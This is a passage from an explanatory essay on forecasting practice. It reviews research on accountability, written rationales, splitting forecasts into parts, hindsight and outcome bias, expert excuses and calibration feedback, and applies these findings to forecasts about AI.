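In practice, people usually write down their reasons because someone will read and judge them. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability as who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. Under *process accountability*, forecasters answer for how they reached the forecast, while under *outcome accountability* they answer only for its accuracy.

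Laboratory research long supported process accountability. In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people judge the attitudes of strangers. Those who expected to explain their method (process accountability) made better judgments, while those who expected to answer for the result (outcome accountability) did not improve and became more erratic. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. In one later line of laboratory research, however, having to justify the judgment process lowered people's confidence but did not change their accuracy or strategies.

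The Good Judgment Project ran a much larger test in its fourth season, from August 2014 to June 2015, with 1,850 participants and 137 questions. The project gave forecasters a 90-minute course, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy or an equal mix of both. Everyone could write justifications and update forecasts at any time.

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half came from behavior that had predicted accuracy in the first three seasons:

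- how often people updated their forecasts on a question
- how many links they put in their justifications
- how many news stories they opened on the site
- how many of their comments they marked as "key"

The other half came from ratings of the key comments by other forecasters, about eleven per comment. Participants knew roughly how the score worked but not the formula.

The process group's average forecast had a Brier score of 0.33, compared with 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.28 for the outcome group, on a version of the scale where the worst possible forecast gets 2 instead of 1. The difference between individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups was smaller. They were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones.

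Some of that advantage may have come from feedback. The outcome group received Brier scores about three times a month throughout the season. The process group learned how questions had turned out but did not get a breakdown of their Brier scores until the season ended. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of feedback as well as two kinds of accountability, and one would expect a widening gap if people learn from their scores.

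The process score may also have rewarded the wrong behavior. In all three groups, people who reported using more of the course's advice were more accurate, yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use that advice, did worst. In earlier seasons, when forecasters gained nothing by opening news stories and adding links, these actions may have been signs of a careful forecaster but not the cause of that forecaster's accuracy.

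The project also had forecasters who were accountable for neither process nor outcome, and their average forecast scored 0.41. Their much worse score is only weak evidence that accountability of any kind helps, because they also had no training and the project had recruited them separately. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, reports that accountability generally did not improve performance on highly random or politically charged tasks and sometimes made it worse. Many questions about AI are highly random, politically charged, or both.

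Outcome accountability worked in a tournament where questions kept resolving. A forecast about AI in 2040 can't be given a Brier score for many years, so organizers may have little to judge except the forecaster's process. The experiment suggests that they should not expect judging the process to make forecasts more accurate.

None of these experiments compares a survey that requires rationales with an otherwise identical survey that doesn't. The experiments by Halberstadt and Levine and by Langbehn came closest, but only for sports. There appears to be no newer randomized test of requiring rationales for AI or geopolitical forecasts. Organizers could easily run one by randomly choosing which half of a panel has to write reasons on each question and comparing the scores as questions resolve.

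### What readers gain

Forecasters who share their reasons in teams are more accurate than those who work alone. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) studied 743 participants in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some people to work independently and others to teams of about fifteen. Team members shared news articles, argued about the evidence and exchanged rationales on a website. Because assignment was random, the teams' greater accuracy can't be explained by better forecasters choosing to join them.

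However, this doesn't show that reading rationales caused the teams' improvement. Team members could also see new facts and each other's probabilities, and they may have worked harder because teammates were watching. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project designed the teams to encourage information sharing, motivation and accountability, among other benefits.

Studies of the *Delphi method* come closer to separating these causes. In a Delphi study, people make forecasts anonymously, see feedback from the rest of the group, and forecast again, usually for several rounds. Researchers can give some groups only a summary of everyone's numbers and others the written reasons.

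Rowe and Wright (1996) compared showing people others' reasons, showing them the median forecast, and simply asking them to forecast again. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be toward the right answer. The larger changes in the other two conditions did not tend to improve accuracy. This suggests that reasons help people judge when to change their minds, while a median mostly shows them whether the group's forecasts are higher or lower than their own.

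A later experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl (2005) gave weaker support for sharing reasons. Accuracy improved over the rounds both for people who saw a statistical summary and for people who saw written rationales, but not for people who got no feedback. With either kind of feedback, the majority also pulled the minority toward its view, even when the majority was wrong.

The Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment also tested whether comments changed their readers' forecasts. After reading a comment, raters could update their own forecast and credit the comment for the change. The process group was the least accurate at forecasting, but its comments were the most persuasive, leading to an update 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the outcome group.

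Across all groups, 85% of the updates made the reader's forecast more accurate. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without a baseline, because the status quo usually holds on many geopolitical questions, and any comment that nudges readers toward "nothing will happen" will improve most of their forecasts. Process accountability made comments more convincing, which led to more useful updates, but the average improvement per update was about the same whichever group had written the comment.

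The raters also rated the process group's comments as more useful, but that advantage disappeared after the project controlled for comment length and the number of course concepts the commenters reported using.

### The limits of persuasion about AI

The XPT was a much harder test, because participants started with very different views and the most important questions would not resolve for decades. Participants first forecast alone and wrote rationales, then worked in teams and read what other people had written.

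The participants exchanged millions of words over several months, but their views barely converged, according to the organizers' 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*. They disagreed most about AI. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a more intensive version with two small groups, one worried about AI risk and one skeptical. Each participant spent dozens of hours reading, forecasting and discussing. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170.

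Neither result shows that one side reasoned badly. No outcome was available to settle the argument, and most participants had probably heard the main arguments before. In the Good Judgment Project, a comment could give readers a fact they had missed, such as a deadline or an official statement, and they could expect to learn the outcome within months. A rationale about AI can also give readers a checkable fact they had missed, such as the two-year rule for Millennium Prize Problems. It will probably help much less when a reader already knows the argument and disagrees with one of its assumptions.

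## Splitting a forecast into parts

Two people who disagree about an AI forecast may agree on most of the assumptions behind it. If they both split the forecast into parts, they can see which assumption divides them. Forecasters, though, usually split a forecast because they hope several easy estimates will combine into a better forecast than one hard guess. Whether this works depends mostly on how well they know the parts and whether the errors in their estimates tend to go in the same direction.

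### Three ways to split a forecast

A forecaster might estimate a chatbot's yearly subscription revenue by multiplying the number of users, the share who pay, and the yearly price. For example, if 5% of 1 billion users paid $200 a year, revenue would be $10 billion.

**Chaining conditional probabilities.** Some outcomes need several events to happen. The forecaster estimates the probability of the first event, then of the second given that the first has happened, and so on:

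P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B)

**Listing separate routes.** Other outcomes can happen in several ways. The growth of self-driving taxis might stall because of new regulation, a serious accident or a shortage of vehicles. If at most one of these can happen, the forecaster adds their probabilities. If they are independent and can happen together, the forecaster subtracts the chance that none happens from 1. Three independent routes at 20% each give 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%, whereas adding them would give 60%.

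Adding a required step to a forecast can lower the probability but not raise it, and adding an alternative route has the opposite effect. Someone who wants a low or high number can therefore get one by choosing how to split the forecast, even if each estimate looks reasonable.

### How errors in the parts combine

On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, so the errors of the parts add up. The spread of the total error, measured by its variance (the standard deviation squared), is the sum of the parts' variances plus twice the covariance of each pair. For three parts:

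Var(total) = Var₁ + Var₂ + Var₃ + 2(Cov₁₂ + Cov₁₃ + Cov₂₃)

The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to go in the same direction and zero if they are independent. Splitting helps only if the total is smaller than the variance of a direct guess.

Suppose a direct guess has a standard deviation of 1.0 in log10, so that a typical error is a factor of 10. The forecaster replaces it with three parts, each with a standard deviation of 0.4, or a factor of 2.5. If their errors are independent, the combined estimate has a standard deviation of √(3 × 0.4²) = 0.69, or a factor of about 5. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the standard deviation is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, or a factor of about 16, which is worse than the direct guess. The two methods are equally accurate when the correlation between each pair of errors is about 0.54.

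Independence between the parts' errors doesn't guarantee an accurate total if each part is hard to estimate. If the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.6, the total error has a standard deviation of 1.04.

The parts of a forecast about AI can easily be wrong in the same direction. Someone who is too optimistic about chatbots may overestimate the number of users, the share who pay and the price. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) note in *Judgmental Decomposition* that if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). They suggest using different experts or sources of information for different parts, which should make the errors less alike.

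### Experiments with people

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) asked 151 students to estimate up to five quantities, including how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students estimated each quantity directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes and how many cigarettes there are in a pound of tobacco. The researchers measured each error as a ratio, so an estimate five times too high and one five times too low both scored 5.

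In one group of classes, the median error on the tobacco question was a factor of 103 for direct estimates and 2.1 for split estimates. The improvement was much smaller in the other two groups, where the error fell from 18.0 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7. Splitting made almost no difference to the easiest question, the number of American families. Across 13 comparisons, split estimates were significantly better in nine and slightly worse in one.

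The researchers had written the smaller questions themselves. In a side test, 11 students who had to split two problems on their own did worse than 11 who received ready-made breakdowns, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance. An organizer who tells forecasters to "break the question down" may therefore get less benefit than the main experiment suggests.

MacGregor and Armstrong suspected that splitting works mainly for very large numbers that people know little about. They tested this with 280 people and ten quantities, and averaged the error ratios for each:

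| Quantity | True value | Error of direct estimates | Error of split estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
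| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's pants made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the result for large numbers as roughly a 20-fold improvement, but they got this figure by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios instead gives a median improvement of about fourfold.

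Splitting helped people avoid very large errors more than it helped them make precise estimates. Across all ten quantities, 10.9% of the direct estimates and 9.0% of the split ones were within 10% of the true value. Both groups were very overconfident, since they expected 38.9% and 32.6% of their estimates, respectively, to be that close.

Splitting worked badly on the question about Argentine immigrants because people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors were not independent. One part was the US population, which the median participant got wrong by a factor of about two, but which anyone making a real forecast could look up.

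MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend splitting an estimate only when the total is very uncertain, the total probably has at least seven digits, and people can estimate the parts better than the total. MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also recommends splitting mainly for highly uncertain quantities, such as those in the millions or in an unfamiliar unit, and warns that multiplying the parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

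People are bad at noticing when a very large number is absurd. One of the 1975 questions was about a contest in which Philadelphia high school students sent 66.5 million postcards to a radio station. MacGregor and Armstrong admit that a typing error changed this to 66.5 billion in the published paper, and that later papers repeated the figure without question. The Philadelphia area had about five million people, so 66.5 billion would have been more than 13,000 postcards per resident.

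The participants in these experiments estimated existing facts, while a forecast adds uncertainty about how the facts will change. Still, the conditions give a rough guide for AI. The number of calculations needed to train a leading AI model has more than 25 digits, and few people have an intuition for it, so it is a good candidate for splitting, as in Bio Anchors, Cotra's 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Scores on a familiar benchmark lie between 0 and 100 and usually show a recent trend, so splitting a forecast of next year's score could easily add more error than it removes.

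### Long chains

Suppose an outcome needs six steps and a forecaster gives each one 80%, so the outcome gets 0.8⁶ = 26%. Small changes to every step change the total a lot. It would be 53% at 90% per step and 12% at 70%. A forecaster who shades every step a little toward 50% out of caution will therefore end up more confident that the outcome won't happen.

The calculation is also wrong if the 80% figures aren't conditional on the earlier steps happening. For example, AI progress might be equally likely to be fast, with a 98% chance for each step, or slow, with a 62% chance for each step. Each step then has an overall chance of 80%, but the probability that all six happen is ½ × 0.98⁶ + ½ × 0.62⁶ = 47%, not 26%. Each success is evidence that progress is fast, so the correct conditional probability rises from 80% for the first step to 95% for the sixth. People who think about each step separately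 can easily miss this.

One remedy is to estimate the outcome separately for the fast and slow cases, then weight each estimate by the probability of that case. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) analyzes how the number of cases affects the forecast's precision. More cases can account for more of the dependence, but each one requires further estimates that could be wrong.

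A chain also covers only one path to the outcome. If a second, independent path has a 20% chance, the probability in the 26% example rises to 1 − 0.74 × 0.8 = 41%. Critics of a prediction can always find more steps that supposedly must happen first, so it helps to ask whether the outcome could happen without each one.

### Missing routes and unpacked ones

Lists of routes have the opposite weakness, because people forget what isn't on them. Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed people a tree of reasons a car might not start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Some participants saw a version with several branches missing. They should have moved those branches' probability to "all other problems", but they were quite insensitive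 to what was missing. People also judged a branch to be more important when the researchers presented it as two branches.

*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by missing branches but still did not adjust fully for them. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for the bias: availability (the missing causes don't come to mind), ambiguity about what belongs in each category, and the credibility of the tree.

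Doctors make similar mistakes. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital physicians. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others gave probabilities for the same list with three more diagnoses added, including appendicitis. The added diagnoses and the long list's "none of the above" should together get the same probability as the short list's "none of the above". Instead, they got 69%, while the short list's "none of the above" got 50%. The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

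The same researchers asked 52 other physicians about a heart attack patient, and each physician judged the probability of just one of four possible outcomes. The outcomes ranged from dying in the hospital to living more than ten years, and exactly one of them had to happen. The average probabilities added up to 164%. When the only two outcomes were surviving the hospital stay or not, separate groups of medical students gave probabilities that added up to 99%.

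To explain this, Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. They argued that spelling out the possibilities within an event ("unpacking" it) raises its judged probability, while spelling out the alternatives lowers it. But experiments by Wisniewski and others found no general increase from unpacking, and a decrease when the description singled out atypical examples.

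Two forecasters with the same beliefs may give different probabilities if one judges the chance that AI progress "slows down" and the other judges the chance that it slows down because of chip shortages, regulation, a lack of data or anything else. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, rather than comparing one specific possibility with everything else. For an AI question, that means also listing reasons why progress might continue.

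### Tests with statistical models and language models

Decomposition was too rare in the Good Judgment Project's rationales to study there, so most recent evidence comes from computer models. A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of variables in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which, so in principle it could handle the dependence that simple chains leave out. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) tested such networks on 694,442 forecasts from the project, but it is less relevant to decomposition than it sounds because it did not split the questions. Its variables described the forecasts: the probability given, its distance from the crowd's forecast, the days left and the forecaster's past accuracy.

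Martin scored each method on how consistently it gave higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The networks reached about 0.94 at best, while a weighted and adjusted crowd forecast reached 0.985. Networks that learned how the variables depended on each other did no better than networks that treated them as independent. The crowd forecast probably already contained most of the useful information, and the networks lost some by sorting continuous numbers into a few categories. The result is weak evidence on whether splitting a question into parts helps, but it shows that modeling dependence between variables doesn't guarantee a better forecast.

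Two experiments with language models tested the effect of splitting alone. One of them, *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025), tested four models on 100 questions with 38 different prompts. Three of the prompts asked for decomposition: splitting up the event, splitting up the time period, or making a Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from simpler guesses). Compared with a plain request for a probability, these prompts changed the Brier score by +0.007, −0.008 and +0.008, all small enough to be due to chance. They also moved the models' forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 percentage points to 16 or 17.

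Two prompts based on conditional reasoning clearly made accuracy worse. Telling models to start from an initial probability and update it on specific information raised the Brier score by 0.03. In a second study with six models, a prompt written by superforecasters raised it by 0.023. That prompt told the model to think of two or three related statements, give the odds of the outcome if each were true, and then settle on a final answer. It didn't ask for the probability of each statement or the odds of the outcome if the statement were false, and a full calculation needs both. Its failure is poor evidence against conditional forecasts that include every part.

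Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, found a small improvement from splitting questions into subquestions. For each of 500 questions, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions. GPT-5 researched and forecast each one, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the main question. The subquestions improved Gemini 3 Pro's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the questions, forecasts with subquestions scored better in 94.4% of the samples, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

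Splitting may not have caused the improvement. The version with subquestions also had more research, and the agents did that research two days later. The gain came entirely from better calibration, while the model became slightly worse at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Adjusting all the original forecasts for overconfidence might have achieved a similar gain. There was also no stated rule for how Gemini should use the subforecasts.

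Neither experiment provides much evidence about human forecasters. A language model can research five subquestions for each of 500 questions without getting tired or bored, and asking it to split a question also makes it write more before answering. People may guess the parts carelessly to save effort, or choose parts that produce the total they already had in mind. Bosse and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by hiding the main question from the model that forecast the subquestions. A survey could do the same by giving different parts to different people.

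### Parts that others can check

Even when splitting a forecast doesn't improve it, others can check each part separately. Suppose the chatbot in the first example earns $30 billion instead of the predicted $10 billion, because it has 1.5 billion users and 10% of them pay $200 each. The forecaster was right about the price but too low by a factor of 1.5 on users and 2 on the share who pay, which together explain the threefold error.

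A correct total can also hide mistakes. If there were 2 billion users and only 2.5% of them paid, revenue would be exactly the predicted $10 billion, even though two of the three estimates were off by a factor of two. Someone who checked only the total would trust the same reasoning next time, when the errors might not cancel out.

Forecasters learn less from chains and lists. If the second step of a chain never happens, the probabilities for the later steps can't be tested, because they applied only if it did. If an outcome happens by a route the forecaster had put under "anything else", the list was incomplete, but one case can't show whether the probabilities of the listed routes were too high.

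All of this works only if someone eventually measures the parts. A company may announce its revenue without saying how many of its users pay, and nobody will officially rule on whether the world turned out to be "fast" or "slow". So the split that gives the most accurate forecast may not be the easiest to check.

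## Whether feedback and postmortems improve later forecasts

Forecasters who write a postmortem already know the outcome, which can change what they remember expecting and how good their reasoning looks to them. They may then draw a false lesson, which could make their next forecast worse.

### Misremembering what one expected

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One account described a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students read only the account. The others also read a sentence that presented one of the four outcomes as the true one, whether or not it was.

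| Outcome | Average probability, no ending given | Average probability when presented as the true ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the real outcome) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely every time, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In a second experiment, students who knew the "true" ending had to answer as if they didn't, and the shift was still 9.2 points. In a third, students had to guess how people who didn't know the ending had answered, and the shift was 8.7 points. So reviewers can't simply decide to ignore the outcome, and asking a colleague to do the review probably won't help much.

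The ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers became cautious only after some sharp defeats. On a seven-point scale, students rated this fact's importance 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." This effect on importance may be a bigger problem for postmortems than the shift in probabilities, because a postmortem is mostly a judgment about which facts mattered.

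It is sometimes reasonable to raise a probability after the event. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four identical wars, and then sees them win a fifth, should raise their estimate of the Gurkhas' chances in a sixth. But they would be wrong to believe they had held that higher estimate before the fifth war.

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures.

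Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested how well people remembered their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Israeli students gave probabilities for fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. The researchers later asked them, without warning, to recall those probabilities. After two weeks, 67% of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had for events they believed had happened. After three to six months, 84% did. The bias was much weaker for events they believed had not happened.

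According to a line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data, students who thought an event had happened typically remembered a 20% forecast as about 61%. Some of this error is probably ordinary forgetting, since people who can't recall a number have to guess, but the guesses went in different directions for events that had happened and events that hadn't.

These students would have had trouble learning from their mistakes because they no longer knew they had made them. They believed that about 10% of the events they had called impossible had happened, along with 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. But hardly any of the events they remembered calling unlikely had happened. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50%. This person may resolve to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, but will be surprised again when the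 next 30% event happens.

Having made a forecast did little to keep people from misremembering it. The researchers also asked students who had never made a forecast what they would have predicted before the trips, and their answers were biased in much the same way. A written record protects forecasters from this bias because they can look up the number they gave.

### Judging the reasoning by the result

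Reviewers who know exactly what a forecaster said can still think worse of the reasoning because the result was bad. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) had 20 students rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose bypass surgery for a man with chest pain. The surgery would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across seven such pairs of cases, success raised the rating by 0.70.

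People told Baron and Hershey that outcomes should not affect ratings of decision quality. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated their experiment with 692 people and also found that outcomes affected the ratings.

Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which the outcome is fair evidence. If we don't know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Over a series of similar decisions, the results can show that the assumed odds were wrong. Both points apply to forecasts. The students could take the 8% death rate as given, but a forecaster's 8% is itself in doubt, so it counts against the forecast if the event happens. How much it counts depends on what else the reviewer knows. A reviewer with a full rationale doesn't have to guess from the outcome whether the forecaster checked the resolution criteria or looked up a base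 rate.

The simplest way to keep the outcome from biasing reviewers is to have them assess the rationale before the question resolves, or to hide the outcome from them. Hiding the outcome is hard for famous AI results, which most qualified reviewers will have heard about.

### What experts say when they are wrong

Before the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock studied political experts for almost 20 years and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Many experts whose forecasts had failed did not think the failure reflected badly on their views. Some had predicted in 1988 that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. They pointed out that the hardliners' coup of 1991 had almost succeeded. Others had expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue and said it might well have done so without F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela.

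Tetlock took these defenses seriously because each is sometimes correct. The table lists the main ones, with a condition under which each would be reasonable.

| Defense | When it is reasonable |
|---|---|
| "The conditions I assumed never came about." | The forecast stated those conditions. |
| "Something from outside intervened." | The forecast explicitly excluded such events. |
| "I was almost right." | There is evidence that it was close, apart from the forecaster's own theory. |
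| "Only the timing was off." | The forecaster also gave probabilities for later dates. |
| "Nobody can predict these things." | The forecaster said so beforehand and gave a cautious probability. |
| "I made the right mistake." | The forecaster was giving a warning and labeled it as one. |
| "Unlikely things sometimes happen." | The forecaster's other unlikely events happen about as often as stated. |

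The second defense is weaker than it sounds because a probability has to include the chance of wars, accidents and new laws, unless the question says otherwise. Someone who gave 90% and was then surprised by a new regulation should have given less, even if no one could have foreseen that particular regulation.

A forecaster's claim to have been almost right is easiest to check when the forecast was about a quantity. If a forecaster said that an AI system would score at least 80% on a benchmark by December and the best one scored 79%, the forecast was clearly close. But nobody can measure how close the Soviet coup came to succeeding. When closeness can't be measured, it helps to ask whether the forecaster would accept the same excuse from a rival, and whether they also look for correct forecasts that were almost wrong. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock's experts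 often wanted credit for near misses, but almost none suggested excusing other people on the same grounds.

Most disagreement about AI progress is about timing, so "only the timing was off" is a weak defense of an AI forecast. It is a fair defense of the claim that something will happen eventually. But a forecaster who expected a capability by 2027 and sees it arrive in 2035 was wrong about how fast AI improves, which is probably what the forecast was meant to predict. The defense is much stronger if the forecaster wrote "15% by 2027, 50% by 2032 and 80% by 2040", because arrival in 2035 fits that forecast well.

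The "right mistake" defense confuses how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance can sensibly recommend preparing for it, but should still forecast 5%. Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and for mistakes on the safe side, but according to Collins, this did not close the gap between the less and more accurate experts.

Experts also seem to have used these defenses to protect their views. The more confident they had been, the more likely they were to use them, and those who strongly defended a failed forecast tended not to lower their confidence afterward. Experts who did not defend their failed forecasts became less confident.

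Tetlock also measured how much experts changed their minds compared with how much they should have. Suppose an expert is 80% sure of one theory and 20% sure of its rival. The first theory gives an event a 20% chance and the rival gives it 60%. If the event happens, the expert should now believe the first theory with a probability of

(0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 57%,

which is a drop of 23 points. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, reports that "foxes", experts who drew on many small ideas, made about 59% of the change that such a calculation required. "Hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big idea, made 19% of it and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. In this example, the fox would end up at about 66% and the hedgehog at about 76%.

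### What a written record can fix

A record establishes what number the forecaster gave, for which date, and under which conditions, so it corrects the memory errors that Fischhoff and Beyth found and rules out some of the experts' defenses. But the number alone isn't enough, as Cotra's revenue forecast showed.

A written rationale shows which reasons the forecaster considered, but not how much each one counted. If a forecaster lists five reasons and one later seems to have predicted the outcome, both the forecaster and the reviewer may easily decide it was the main one. Forecasters can prevent this by ranking their reasons, or by writing down how much their probability would change if a particular reason proved false.

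A written record can't show whether the Soviet coup nearly succeeded, or whether a forecaster who gave a 10% chance to something that then happened was unlucky or had a bad model. It also can't prevent outcome bias, since the reviewer reads it after learning the result.

Imagining how events could have gone differently may reduce the feeling that an outcome was inevitable. Tetlock and Lebow (2001) had experts go through the Cuban Missile Crisis day by day and estimate the chance that it would end in violence. Experts who considered other ways the crisis could have gone thought violence remained possible until later in the crisis. But describing an alternative in detail also makes it seem likelier, as does splitting a branch of a fault tree. The experts most open to alternatives changed their estimates the most and were also more likely to give probabilities that contradicted each other.

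Nobody knows how likely a violent end to the crisis was, so we can't tell whose estimates were better. IARPA, the US intelligence research agency that ran the 2011 to 2015 tournament, later set up a program called FOCUS to work on this problem. It used simulated worlds, where organizers can change one event, rerun history and score people's claims about what would have happened. A method that works in a simulation might not work in the real world, where no programmer sets the rules.

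### Three kinds of feedback

Remembering a forecast accurately is only useful if people can learn from comparing it with the outcome. Three kinds of feedback might help them. *Outcome feedback* is information about what happened. *Calibration feedback* compares forecasters' probabilities with how often the events occurred. For example, it might show that their 80% forecasts came true 60% of the time. *Feedback on reasoning*, which psychologists call cognitive feedback, covers how the available evidence relates to the outcome and how the forecaster used that evidence.

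Outcomes alone are hard to learn from because luck can hide a forecaster's errors. Suppose that, in the long run, only 75% of a forecaster's 90% forecasts come true. There is still a 24% chance that at least nine of ten such forecasts will come true, leaving the forecaster with no sign of overconfidence. After a hundred forecasts, the overconfidence would be obvious. A survey as short as AI Digest's, in which several questions depend on the same underlying trends, might take many years to give a forecaster enough evidence.

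*The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992) compared kinds of feedback for people predicting football games over several sessions. Learning the games' results had very little effect. Calibration feedback improved calibration in a single step rather than gradually.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found a similar pattern in *Training for calibration*. In each of eleven sessions, people answered 200 questions and then got detailed feedback on their probabilities. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came right after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions gave much the same result. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others.

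A sudden improvement suggests that forecasters learned something simple, such as to use less extreme numbers. This lesson is useful, and one good report on a large batch of questions seems to be enough to teach it. But it doesn't make anyone better at telling which events will happen, because a forecaster who learns to lower every 90% to 75% still has the same opinions about AI.

Learning about a subject can make people more overconfident in their judgments about it. Stone and Opel (2000) trained people to judge works of art. Feedback on their probabilities improved their calibration but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Teaching them art history improved that ability but made them more overconfident. A postmortem from which forecasters learn a lot about AI chips could therefore make their chip forecasts better informed but too confident, unless they also get feedback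 on their calibration.

Feedback on reasoning comes closest to what a postmortem provides. Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor (1989) reviewed research on it in *Effects of cognitive feedback on performance* and distinguished information about the task from information about the person. For a forecast of AI revenue, task information might be that benchmark scores have predicted revenue poorly, and information about the person might be that this forecaster relies heavily on benchmark scores. They concluded that task information, rather than information about the person, improved people's judgments.

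In the experiments, researchers could supply task information because they had many cases and knew how strongly each piece of evidence was related to the answer. Nobody has that information for AI progress. A postmortem on one forecast can reliably report what the forecaster relied on, but it would help more to find out how well benchmark scores, spending or expert opinion predicted outcomes across dozens of questions.

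The Good Judgment Project provides a rough test of scored practice outside the laboratory. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared forecasters who returned for a second year with newcomers. The returning forecasters had made an average of about 80 forecasts each in the first year and could see their scores and rank. Among forecasters with no training, both groups had an average Brier score of 0.39 in the second year, on a scale from 0 to 2 where lower is better. In the third year, untrained veterans scored 0.36 and untrained newcomers 0.33, but some of the "newcomers" that year had come from other teams in the same tournament.

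A year of forecasting with regular scores thus gave returning forecasters no visible advantage, though they may have differed from newcomers in other ways, and the questions changed each year. Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters improved over the course of a season. Some of that improvement probably occurred because questions usually get easier as their deadlines approach.

Forecasters who updated more often on each question were more accurate in all four years, although in the last year the link was not statistically significant on its own. Chang and colleagues call this "targeted practice", but it could simply mean that people who keep following a question learn the news sooner.

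### Debriefs in other fields

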